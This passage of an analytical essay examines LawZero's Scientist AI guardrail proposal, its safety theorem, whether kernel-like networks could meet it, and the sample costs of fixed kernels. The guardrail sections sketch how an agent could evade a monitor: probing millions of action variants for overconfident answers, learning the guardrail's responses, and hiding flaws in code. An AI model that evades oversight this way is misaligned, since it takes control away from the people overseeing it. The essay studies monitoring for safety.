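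The theorem groups Predictors by their loss J, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Each loss band covers a range of width Δ, so the Predictors in one band are about equally accurate overall. The result is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band among the random networks that exist before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band, which Bengio and colleagues call enrichment. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, then at most one in a million is dangerous after training. The proof is short because the overall share of dangerous Predictors is an average over the bands. The theorem also requires that training never produce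 a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start.

The difficult part is showing that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training could then make dangerous Predictors more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradients or curvature.

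They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

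Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Under the theorem, the answer therefore depends on C_bad and R_shell, and a fixed kernel affects both.

### What a fixed kernel does to enrichment

Bengio and colleagues do not apply the theorem to kernel-like networks, so the analysis from here on is an extrapolation from their definitions.

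Enrichment has a simple bound if training amounts to sampling from the starting distribution with each Predictor reweighted by exp(−βJ), where β sets how strongly training favours a low loss. Consider a band that runs from loss b to b + Δ. No Predictor in it has a weight above exp(−βb), and none has a weight below exp(−β(b + Δ)). In the worst case, all the dangerous Predictors get the highest weight and all the others get the lowest, so the dangerous share grows by at most

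exp(−βb) / exp(−β(b + Δ)) = exp(βΔ)

With βΔ = 0.1, training would increase the share by at most 11%. The developers could make this increase as small as they liked by choosing narrower bands, but R_shell might rise. For example, if a band in which 1% of Predictors are dangerous splits into equal halves with 0% and 2%, the largest share doubles.

Some wide networks do train this way. The main example, studied by Lee and colleagues, is an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains. Wentworth's post relies on a broader claim by Mingard and colleagues that ordinary training roughly picks at random among the networks that fit the data. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* questions whether this holds for complex tasks, because picking a wide network at random amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, and ordinary networks tend to outperform such regression on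 harder problems.

Lazy gradient descent on all layers is generally not this kind of sampling. Each trained network is a random starting function plus a correction. The trained networks are samples from a posterior only if the correction's kernel is the covariance of the starting functions, which measures how strongly their values at two inputs vary together. In a wide network, the tangent kernel matches this covariance if only the last layer trains. Training the other layers adds terms to the tangent kernel, so it no longer matches and the bound exp(βΔ) no longer applies. Reweighting scales the probabilities of two Predictors with the same loss by the same factor, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and could in principle carry many different starting points towards a dangerous region.

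In the limit of infinite width, lazy training with squared error would also let people calculate the probability of a specific pattern of errors directly, without estimating C_bad. The network's starting outputs follow a joint normal distribution, and training only shifts and linearly combines them. The trained outputs are therefore jointly normal too, with a mean and covariance that people can calculate.

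Subtracting a network's initial output is a common way to make it lazy, but it conflicts with the theorem. Every random network then gives the same answers before training, so the starting distribution contains only one Predictor. Any change to those answers during training produces a Predictor that had zero probability at the start, which the theorem does not allow. At infinite width, every training run would also end with the same Predictor. Knowing that dangerous functions are rare would no longer help, because the developers would have to establish whether that one function was dangerous.

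### Errors that move together

The examples from Go and the chatbot rely mainly on errors being independent, and a smooth kernel removes that independence. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor's harm estimates on 20 queries are all at least one standard deviation too low. A normally distributed error is that low with probability 0.159, so for 20 independent errors the probability is 0.159²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶.

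If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, each error is √0.9 times a random draw shared by all 20 queries, plus √0.1 times an independent draw of its own. Averaging over the shared draw gives a probability of about 0.05 that all 20 estimates are too low. This happens roughly when the shared draw is at least 1.7 standard deviations below its mean. Adding more queries helps little. With 10,000 queries, as in the chatbot example, the probability is still about 0.01, compared with about 10⁻⁷⁹⁹⁵ for independent errors.

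A kernel-like network could easily have correlations this high. If the covariance of its errors follows the bell-shaped kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the errors on two queries have a correlation of 0.9 when the queries are 0.46 apart. The safety questions in the chatbot example would probably be close together, since they all concern the same kind of gradual influence on different users. Such a Predictor would have no goal and no hidden search, but it would still count as dangerous under the theorem if the errors let the harm happen. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes only when they are uncoordinated, and the kernel would coordinate these errors.

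Their paper allows for this possibility in a remark on anisotropy, where errors vary more in some directions than in others. If the errors that lead to harm line up with the directions in which random Predictors vary most, dangerous Predictors can be much more common than they would be if errors varied equally in every direction. In the example with 20 queries, 90.5% of the total variance lies in the direction where all the errors rise or fall together, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

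In the paper's formula for an even spread, the bound on the share of dangerous Predictors depends heavily on the number of directions. Suppose that the directions relevant to harm account on average for 1% of a Predictor's squared error, and that a Predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least 50%. The formula then puts the share of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁵ with 10,000 directions, but only below 10⁻³⁵ with 100. A smooth kernel concentrates the variation in a few directions, so the effective number of directions can be far smaller than the number of queries.

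But smoothness also spreads corrections between queries. If training removes the error on one of the 20 queries, and the correction uses the same kernel, the probability that the other 19 estimates all stay that low is about one in a million. Training also removes shared errors first. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* explains that a lazily trained network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues fastest. If the tangent kernel on these 20 queries had the same correlations as the errors, the shared error would shrink 181 times as fast as the differences between queries. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions substantial weight, which would provide such corrections. The danger is greatest for kinds of harm that don't resemble anything in the training data.

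The guardrail itself may be harder to fix. It withholds an answer if the Predictor's log-odds of harm are higher by some margin when the system releases the answer than when it withholds it. The two queries behind this comparison can be identical except for one clause, so a smooth kernel may hardly distinguish between them. If f is the learned part of the log-odds and the kernel assigns every query a similarity of 1 to itself, then

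|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

where ‖f‖ measures how sharply the learned function can vary. At a similarity of 0.99 the square root is 0.14, and at 0.9999 it is 0.014. Unless ‖f‖ is large, the estimated difference stays below the margin and the guardrail releases the answer, even if the Predictor is fairly accurate on each query separately. The developers would need a kernel that is very sensitive to that one clause, and they would have to choose it before training.

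## How capable would the network have to be to matter?

If a guardrail's Predictor is too weak to tell two queries apart, the guardrail lets harm through even though it has no goal. How accurate the Predictor has to be depends on its use. LawZero wants Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail on other AI systems and to help human scientists. To compete with today's leading systems, it might also have to replace AI agents that do research themselves.

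### A guardrail on other AI systems

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The Predictor would then have to judge the actions an AI agent proposes.

Because harmful actions are rare, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the errors are independent, an agent that needs 200 harmless actions to finish a task has a 13% chance of finishing without being blocked. The guardrail would have to block only about one in 10,000 harmless actions for half of the blocked actions to be harmful.

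The Predictor's probabilities must distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, as well as match how often harm occurs. In this example, a Predictor that gave every action a 0.01% risk would be right on average but useless. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action, and the difference would always be zero, so the guardrail would let every action through.

Even a better Predictor makes errors, so Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin. Suppose people accept a risk of up to 1% and the Predictor's estimates are within 0.2 percentage points of the Bayesian posterior. The scaffold can then safely release any answer with an estimated risk below 0.8%. If a weaker Predictor's estimates can be off by a full percentage point, the scaffold can't release anything, because no estimate is below the new cutoff of zero. The developers could drop the margin to make the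 guardrail usable, but it would then release some answers with a risk of almost 2%.

Long tasks require even more precision because small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. If the increases in log-odds add up, a budget of 1 for 100 releases allows each an increase of 0.01. The Predictor would have to detect when an action raised the probability of harm from 1.00% to 1.01%.

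The safety theorem doesn't cover these failures, because it excludes uncoordinated, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also doesn't protect against a hazard that the posterior itself underestimates because the data contain too little about it.

The guardrail also has to be accurate on the questions an agent chooses, not just on typical ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident answers become rarer with more training but accept that some will remain. If one query in a million gets an overconfident answer, an agent that tries a million random variants of a harmful action has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An agent that had learned how the guardrail responds would probably need far fewer attempts.

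Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the fully adversarial case is hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that training does not push the agent towards actions on which the guardrail is unreliable. But this isn't possible when LawZero attaches a guardrail to another company's finished agent. The main protection then is that the Predictor estimates its own uncertainty and the scaffold rejects actions when that uncertainty is high.

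Many of the relevant questions are about people. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a guardrail has to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, and that theories of human behavior have much less predictive power than theories in natural science. A Bayesian system can represent this uncertainty with wide ranges of possible outcomes, but Worden notes that it may then block more actions. A guardrail could therefore be excellent at chemistry and still be too cautious to use in a chatbot.

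It is not clear how capable the guardrail has to be compared with the agent it monitors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computation because it specializes in predicting harm, but he also said that a smarter agent could defeat a small monitor. Both can be true if recognizing harm is easier than planning it. That seems plausible when an agent tries to delete a company's backups, but less plausible when it hides a subtle flaw in encryption code, because the guardrail would have to analyze the code about as well as the agent does.

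The network could be less capable if the guardrail supplements other monitors. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that even a much less intelligent Predictor would be an independent judge. If a company's own monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the Predictor misses 40%, together they miss 2%, provided their errors are independent. The Predictor would still need a low rate of false alarms, and the errors would be less independent if an agent looked for actions that fool both monitors. Still, adding the Predictor to other monitors is probably the most realistic way for a fairly weak network to improve safety.

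### Scoring hypotheses for scientists

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes a research tool that would generate hypotheses and reason about their probability, in fields from medicine to climate change. Modest accuracy could already make such a tool useful. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work and a laboratory can test 20. Testing 20 at random would find 0.2 working drugs on average, while testing the Predictor's top 20 would find one if working drugs were five times as common there as in the full list.

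The ranking matters more here than the exact probabilities, and the main harm from an error is a wasted experiment. Worden is generally skeptical of neural networks but considers them safe to use in research if a competent scientist critically checks the output.

However, the Predictor has to be informative about questions that nobody has answered yet. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would teach us, which is called its information gain:

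information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A positive result has a 90% probability under one theory and 10% under the other. The experiment would then reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. If a weak Predictor estimates these probabilities as 60% and 40%, the estimated gain falls to 0.03 bits. The scientists might then skip an experiment that would have made one theory 90% likely.

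Wiblin asked whether the system might answer "I don't know" all the time. Bengio replied that its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1 where it had too little data or training, and that he wants it to have this humility. Such answers would lead a guardrail to block actions. They would do little damage in a research aid, but scientists would have no reason to use it.

A kernel-like network could plausibly be good enough for some of this work, for example if closely related compounds have similar effects and the kernel assigns them high similarity. Ranking hypotheses that depend on a new mechanism would be harder.

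### Replacing research agents

A system that replaced research agents would have to do the whole job of research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that, coupled with automated laboratories, generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and then repeat the cycle.

How capable the network must be to compete with such systems depends on how well they can come up with new ideas. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, the British research funding agency where Rowstron and Chadha work, describes an ongoing debate about whether these systems can infer new rules or only derive simple consequences of what they have seen. If they can only derive consequences, a Predictor that did so reliably might be able to compete, but if they can infer new rules, Scientist AI would have to do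 so too.

To replace these agents, Scientist AI would have to produce ideas and carry out long chains of work, not just use its Predictor to rank other people's ideas. The scaffold could do part of the searching, and in mathematics a proof checker could catch the Predictor's mistakes. Most sciences have no such checker, so the Predictor would have to identify which ideas are worth an expensive experiment.

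A common objection is that a system that does not act cannot run experiments and will therefore fall behind. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run code and use other tools, as long as the Predictor uses the results only as information and is not rewarded for steering the world. Wiblin also raised the practical problem that earlier AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio answered that the system could learn such skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

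This makes the replacement possible in principle, but Bengio expects that an agentic version would need about as much computation and as large a network as the best existing systems. The agentic version's safety would also need a separate argument, because the 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor.

### The design relies on compression

Bengio and colleagues do not assume a kernel-like network for any of these uses. Their case for accuracy depends on the network learning shared representations that compress the data. Suppose 100 sources each state whether a compound is toxic, and each is right 95% of the time. A model that treats the statements as independent coin tosses needs 100 bits to encode them. A model that includes the compound's actual toxicity needs 1 bit for that fact and about 0.29 bits per source to encode the errors, or about 30 bits in total. Bengio and colleagues assume that,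 with enough data, explanations based on such facts will typically dominate the posterior.

They expect compression to help with language too. A claim and a record of somebody making it use the same words, so learning one representation for both saves space. Paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all help to determine the claim's meaning. A network that gave the words a different, hidden meaning would need a longer description, and would have to explain the data better to make up for the extra length.

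This argument probably does not carry over to a fixed kernel, a case Bengio and colleagues do not discuss. Training could not create the shared representation, so the kernel would have to supply it from the start. If the kernel gave English and French sentences no similarity to each other, evidence in one language would never affect answers in the other, however much data the network had. Kernel regression does favor simple functions, but only in the sense that they vary smoothly according to the kernel, which does not mean they have short descriptions.

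Whenever somebody makes a claim, the design also requires the Explainer to consider whether the claim is true. This would give a kernel-like network training signals about facts as well as about what people say, but the kernel would still determine which other questions those signals affected.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the Predictor with paraphrases, translations and pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert something or report that somebody asserted it. With a fixed kernel, developers could run some of these tests before training by checking whether the kernel rates the right statements as similar. A kernel that failed would not be worth training with.

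Bengio and colleagues also argue that the Predictor can keep all the predictive power of a language model. For the text "The cat sat on the", developers could define a statement for each possible next word, which is true if the text continues with that word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements would then be the same kind of prediction that a language model makes. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a Predictor that does its job well must retain the information needed to predict text, and could do so with the same architectures, data and computing power as a language model. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it.

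The same reasoning suggests testing a kernel-like network by comparing how well it predicts text with an ordinary language model trained on the same data. If it did much worse, its answers would probably also be far from the Bayesian posterior, at least for statements about text. It might still work as a guardrail against a narrow type of harm, but the published argument for accuracy would not support using it more broadly.

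### Accuracy, safety and cost

LawZero states that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It reasons that the training score penalizes every departure from the posterior, and that serious harm would take many coordinated departures. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler argument that doesn't need the theorem. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, its guardrail approaches the exact posterior's guardrail. They assume that the exact posterior's guardrail would keep the risk low enough over a whole deployment, so in the limit the Predictor's guardrail would too.

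These arguments support the claim that making a given Predictor more accurate also makes it safer. They don't show that developers can restrict the network for safety without losing accuracy. If a fixed kernel kept the Predictor away from the posterior no matter how long it trained, the argument in the appendix would no longer apply.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model with the same data and computing power. He told 80,000 Hours that it would reason in a more structured way and learn causal mechanisms, which stay the same when circumstances change. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was skeptical because AI companies would presumably invest more in the approach if this were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics came out in July 2026,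 but it does not measure capability.

LawZero plans to do that in two ways. It would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio said that in early experiments, most of the openly available models did worse on standard tests after even a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. The drop in scores makes it hard to tell whether the new training method itself reduces capability.

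According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics also think that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory, and that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems advance so fast and cost so much to match. At the time of the interview in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, while a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, a large increase but still far short of the billions needed. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still under construction in November.

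Bengio proposes to start small. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says the point is to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. He also argues that an early guardrail that did not meet every condition of the theory could still reduce the risks enough to gain time for a more ambitious system.

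Bengio does not expect training to cost much more than training ordinary models of the same size, because Scientist AI can use the same architectures and benefit from the industry's improvements to them. Wiblin estimated, and Bengio agreed, that a separate monitor as capable as the agent would still roughly double the total computation. A kernel-like network would probably benefit less from shared methods, because AI companies develop their training methods for networks that learn features.

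## How many examples does a fixed similarity measure need to learn a rule?

Bengio argued against kernel methods long before he proposed Scientist AI. Many of these methods use a local kernel, under which distant examples have almost no similarity. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux pointed out that the number of examples such a method needs to learn a function can grow in proportion to the number of times the function goes up and down, even if the function has a short description.

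With the bell-shaped kernel from the earlier two-example calculation, the method's output is a weighted sum of n bell curves of equal width, one per example. Along a straight line, such a sum can change sign at most 2n times, so the method needs at least n examples to reproduce a rule whose answer switches between yes and no 2n times along that line. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe a wavy boundary between two classes. A line through the waves crosses the boundary 19 times, so a kernel method needs at least 10 examples to reproduce it. A method that could represent the wave itself would need only a few numbers, however far the wave continued. The 10-example minimum applies to reproducing the boundary exactly, and Bengio and LeCun grant that a straight boundary, which takes only two examples, might be good enough if most of the data lay far from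 the waves.

The number of variations multiplies when a rule combines several things. Suppose a program has to detect two small shapes in an image, and each can appear in 10,000 places. A kernel method compares the image with whole stored images, so it needs 100 million stored images, one for every pair of places. A network with local detectors needs only 20,000 detectors, one for each shape in each place. Similarity can also mislead. Bengio and LeCun point out that a U and an O in the same position share more pixels than two U's a few pixels apart.

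Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux's most extreme example is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbors have the opposite answer. They prove that a bell-shaped kernel needs examples of at least half of all possible strings to get every answer right. For 30 bits, that is about 537 million examples. Yet a program that computes parity is very short, so a learner that preferred short programs would need few examples. In 2025, Bengio's group chose a prior with this preference for Scientist AI.

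### A fixed budget of learnability

The 2005 theorems cover the bell-shaped kernel, but a lazily trained network uses its tangent kernel, which need not be local. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit that applies to every kernel. A kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated patterns that can be added together to make any function. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much weight the kernel gives it.

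To measure how well kernel regression learns a pattern, Simon and colleagues train it on n examples of that pattern, then multiply the true and predicted values and average over all inputs. They call the result learnability. If the pattern's average square is 1, the learnability of an eigenfunction lies between 0, when regression has learned nothing about it, and 1, when it has learned it completely. Their conservation law limits the total:

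learnability of pattern 1 + learnability of pattern 2 + … ≤ n

The two sides are equal if the regression fits its training examples exactly. Kernel regression turns a target function into a prediction that depends linearly on the target. Running the regression again on its own prediction changes nothing, because the prediction already fits the examples. The operation is therefore a projection onto a space with n dimensions, one per example. The learnabilities are the diagonal entries of the projection's matrix, and for any projection these entries add up to the number of dimensions of the space it projects onto.

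All patterns share this budget. Simon and colleagues estimate that a pattern with eigenvalue λ has learnability λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the same for all patterns and is set so that their learnabilities add up to n. Suppose a kernel has two patterns with eigenvalue 1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. After 10 examples, κ is about 0.11, so the two favored patterns each have a learnability of 0.90 and the others 0.08. Raising one pattern's eigenvalue increases its learnability but can only reduce that of the others. So no kernel can be good at everything, and developers have to choose one that favors the patterns their task needs.

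### Five relevant bits out of a hundred

Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of five of them. Any five bits could be the relevant ones, so the learner has 75,287,520 candidate rules.

Consider a kernel that treats all bits alike and depends only on how many of them two inputs share. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is of this type. The candidate rules are among its eigenfunctions, and they all have the same eigenvalue because the kernel has no reason to prefer one set of five bits to another. They therefore share the budget equally. A million examples give each rule a learnability of at most

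1,000,000 / 75,287,520 ≈ 0.013

Simon and colleagues show that the average squared error is at least (1 − learnability)², which is 0.97 here. For comparison, always predicting zero, halfway between the possible answers of 1 and −1, gives an error of 1. Reaching a learnability of 0.9 would take at least 68 million examples.

A less symmetrical kernel could do better on some rules but not on average. With a million examples, any kernel's predictions lie in a space of at most a million dimensions. The 75 million rules are uncorrelated, so fitting them all would take 75 million dimensions. The squared error averaged over all the rules is therefore at least 0.98 for every kernel.

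A fixed similarity measure fails here because no example in the data is similar enough to a new input. The closest of a million random examples typically differs from the new input in about 26 bits, and two inputs that differ in 26 randomly placed bits have the same answer only 51% of the time.

The exact Bayesian posterior needs far fewer examples, roughly 30 to 40, to identify the right rule. This assumes that all the rules are equally probable at the start and that the examples contain no errors. Two different rules agree on a random input half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 20 examples, about 72 wrong rules are left, and the posterior's predictions are still close to 50%. The expected number left falls to 0.07 after 30 examples and 0.00007 after 40.

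The posterior has this advantage because it depends on how well each candidate rule fits the known answers. A single example that contradicts a rule reduces that rule's probability to zero, however little the example resembles the current question. Kernel regression cannot do this with any similarity measure, because it weights the known answers using only the inputs.

The papers on kernels do not discuss Scientist AI, but the example suggests a difficulty for a kernel-like Predictor. Generating candidate rules and keeping those that fit the data is mesa-induction, the harmless kind of hidden search. A kernel that rules out all search also rules out mesa-induction, so the Predictor stays far from the posterior it is supposed to approximate.

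If the data contain no errors, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, can then find the relevant bits without checking the candidates one by one. It needs slightly more than 100 examples, but it works for any number of relevant bits. However, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a small amount of noise makes this method fail. Researchers believe that the number of steps must then grow as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant ones.

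Synthetic data would help only partly. Sixty-eight million examples is not many by current standards, but the world model can generate correct ones only if it has already learned the rule. The number of candidate rules also grows quickly with the number of relevant bits. With 10 relevant bits there are 17 trillion candidates, so the kernel would need more than 15 trillion examples to reach a learnability of 0.9, while the posterior would need about 50.

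The example also bears on a debate in the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* about whether very wide networks have a built-in preference for simple functions. The post's author separates two claims. The first is that the functions a random network is likely to compute are simple, which existing proofs cover. The second is that every simple function is reasonably likely, which a learner needs to find any given short theory from little data. The author suspected that the second claim is false for fixed-kernel networks but knew of no formal study. The parity calculation supports this suspicion, because each of the 75 million rules is simple enough to specify in 27 bits.

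### What ordinary networks pay for parities

Networks that learn features do not come close to the posterior on parities either. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network, including transformers, on inputs of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant ones. All of them could reach 100% accuracy, but the number of training steps they needed grew roughly as a power of the input size, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. The error usually hardly changed for most of training, then fell suddenly.

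Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that gradient descent gradually strengthens the network's response to the relevant bits long before its accuracy improves. They also found evidence that training is not a random search, although it looks like one. If it were, some of their million training runs would have succeeded much earlier than usual, and none did.

The slow start comes from a general limit on learners that can only measure how well a guessed rule correlates with the answers. If such a learner has found four of the five bits but guessed the last one wrong, the correlation is zero, the same as for a completely wrong guess. Gradient descent isn't exactly such a learner, but with noisy data it faces a similar limit.

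*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need about d^(k−1) training steps on fresh data to learn the parity of k out of d bits. For five bits out of 100, that is 100 million steps, which, ignoring constants, is no better than the kernel's minimum of 68 million examples. The paper also notes that larger networks can often manage with fewer examples. Even so, parity on random inputs is weak evidence that networks need much less data than kernels, and mainly shows that both are far from the posterior.

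A trained network finds a more compact solution. Barak and colleagues' networks succeeded even at sizes too small for any fixed kernel to fit all the candidate rules with a comfortable margin.

### Rules that have easier parts

Networks have a clearer advantage when part of a rule is easy to find and helps them learn the rest. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, meaning a few weighted sums of its coordinates. In the simplest case, the target is the output of a single unit and depends on one direction. A network can learn this target from about d log d examples, where d is the number of input coordinates, or about 7,000 examples when d = 1,000. Kernel methods that treat all directions alike still have a substantial error even if the number of examples grows as any fixed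 power of d.

For smoother targets, Ghorbani and colleagues give the number of examples a kernel needs. To learn a polynomial of degree ℓ that depends on d₀ hidden directions, it needs about

n ≈ (effective dimension)^ℓ, where effective dimension = max(d₀, d/r²)

Here r² is how many times more the inputs vary along a relevant direction than along an irrelevant one. With 1,024 coordinates, 16 relevant directions and a polynomial of degree 4, the kernel needs about 1,024⁴, or a trillion, examples if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If they vary 64 times more along the relevant directions, it needs only 16⁴, or about 65,000. The kernel can't learn which directions are relevant, but it needs far fewer examples if the inputs already vary more along them. A network can learn the relevant directions from the answers, so the number of examples it needs depends much less on how the inputs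 are distributed.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two rules that use the same three hidden bits, written as 1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The product on the left is a parity. The rule on the right is a staircase, because each term adds only one new bit to those in earlier terms. A network can first learn the correlation between z₁ and the answer, then use it to find z₂, and then z₃. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of bits. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either rule. With 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, that is a billion examples, compared with a thousand for the network learning the staircase.

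A kernel's predictions are linear in the answers, so it in effect learns each term of the staircase separately, and learning z₁ leaves z₁z₂z₃ just as hard to learn as before. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to do science, since researchers often find a simple effect first and then use it to find out what modifies it.

Hierarchical rules also have parts that are useful to learn first. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues generate artificial data the way a grammar generates sentences. A class label produces a short group of symbols, each of these produces another group, and so on for L levels. Each symbol can produce any of m different groups, called "synonyms". A network can recognize synonyms because they correlate with the class in the same way. It can then treat them as a single symbol, which makes the next level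 easier to learn.

Deep networks that learned features needed about (number of classes) × m^L examples. With eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol (m), three levels (L) and groups of two, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. The task has 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and two-layer networks needed examples in proportion to this total. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed, also needed exponentially many examples, even when Cagnetta and colleagues matched the network's structure to the hierarchy.

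Most of this evidence came from experiments. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such hierarchies with about m^L examples. It remains a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more. In their construction, each layer applies fixed random features that approximate a bell-shaped kernel, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. Each layer is kernel-like on its own, but it compares its inputs using what the previous layer has learned, so the whole network has no fixed similarity measure. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar advantage of depth for long staircases, but for a special training method rather than ordinary gradient descent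 on the whole network.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves a separation that holds for every distribution of inputs, not just convenient ones such as independent random bits. The rules have the form "at least one of m conditions is true", and each condition requires certain bits in its own block of m² bits to have particular values. A two-layer network can learn any such rule in time about exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Its hidden layer needs only one training step, after which only the output weights change. A fixed list of features that can represent all the rules must grow exponentially in length with m.

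This settles a question of principle, but the practical advantage may be small. If we ignore constants, the logarithmic factors outweigh the difference between m^(2/3) and m until m is in the tens of millions.

### Transformers and written-out steps

Transformers face much the same obstacle as other networks when they are trained only on inputs and final answers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies rules that apply k functions one after another. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the rule, where N is the size of the task. But a learner that relies on correlations and has realistic compute needs a number of examples that grows as a power of N, with an exponent proportional to k. Developers can avoid needing that many examples by starting with easier tasks or by giving the network the intermediate results.

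For parities, the intermediate result is the parity of the relevant bits processed so far. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favorable guarantee for transformers that write down these intermediate results and a much worse one for transformers that don't. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained a transformer on worked examples of parities with 50, 75 or 90 relevant bits out of 100. When all the examples went through the bits in the same order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. When the order varied, the number needed grew almost in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

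The conservation law suggests that written-out steps would help a kernel too, though these papers do not test this. With five relevant bits, the first step combines two unknown bits, and each of the other three combines the running result with one more. If the kernel receives the running result as an extra input, each step is a parity of two bits out of at most 101, which leaves at most 5,050 candidates. The minimum number of examples for a learnability of 0.9 falls from 68 million to about 4,500 per step. But someone has to supply the correct intermediate results, which requires knowing which bits are relevant. In Scientist AI, the Explainer would propose these steps.

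### When a fixed kernel is enough

Many functions are easier for a kernel to learn than parities. If each of the 100 bits raised or lowered the answer by its own fixed amount, a kernel that favored single bits would have only 100 patterns to learn, and several hundred examples could be enough. No method could do much better without further assumptions, because there are 100 unknown amounts to estimate.

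Kernel methods can also work when a smooth function approximates the target well enough. Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that this is true of many high-dimensional functions, and that the amount of variation matters more than the number of dimensions. When a function varies in every dimension, the number of examples needed rises steeply as dimensions are added. They estimate that, for a broad class of kernel methods, an accuracy that takes 100 examples in one dimension takes 10,000 in six and 100 million in sixteen. If the data lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions, the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of that surface instead, at least for some methods.

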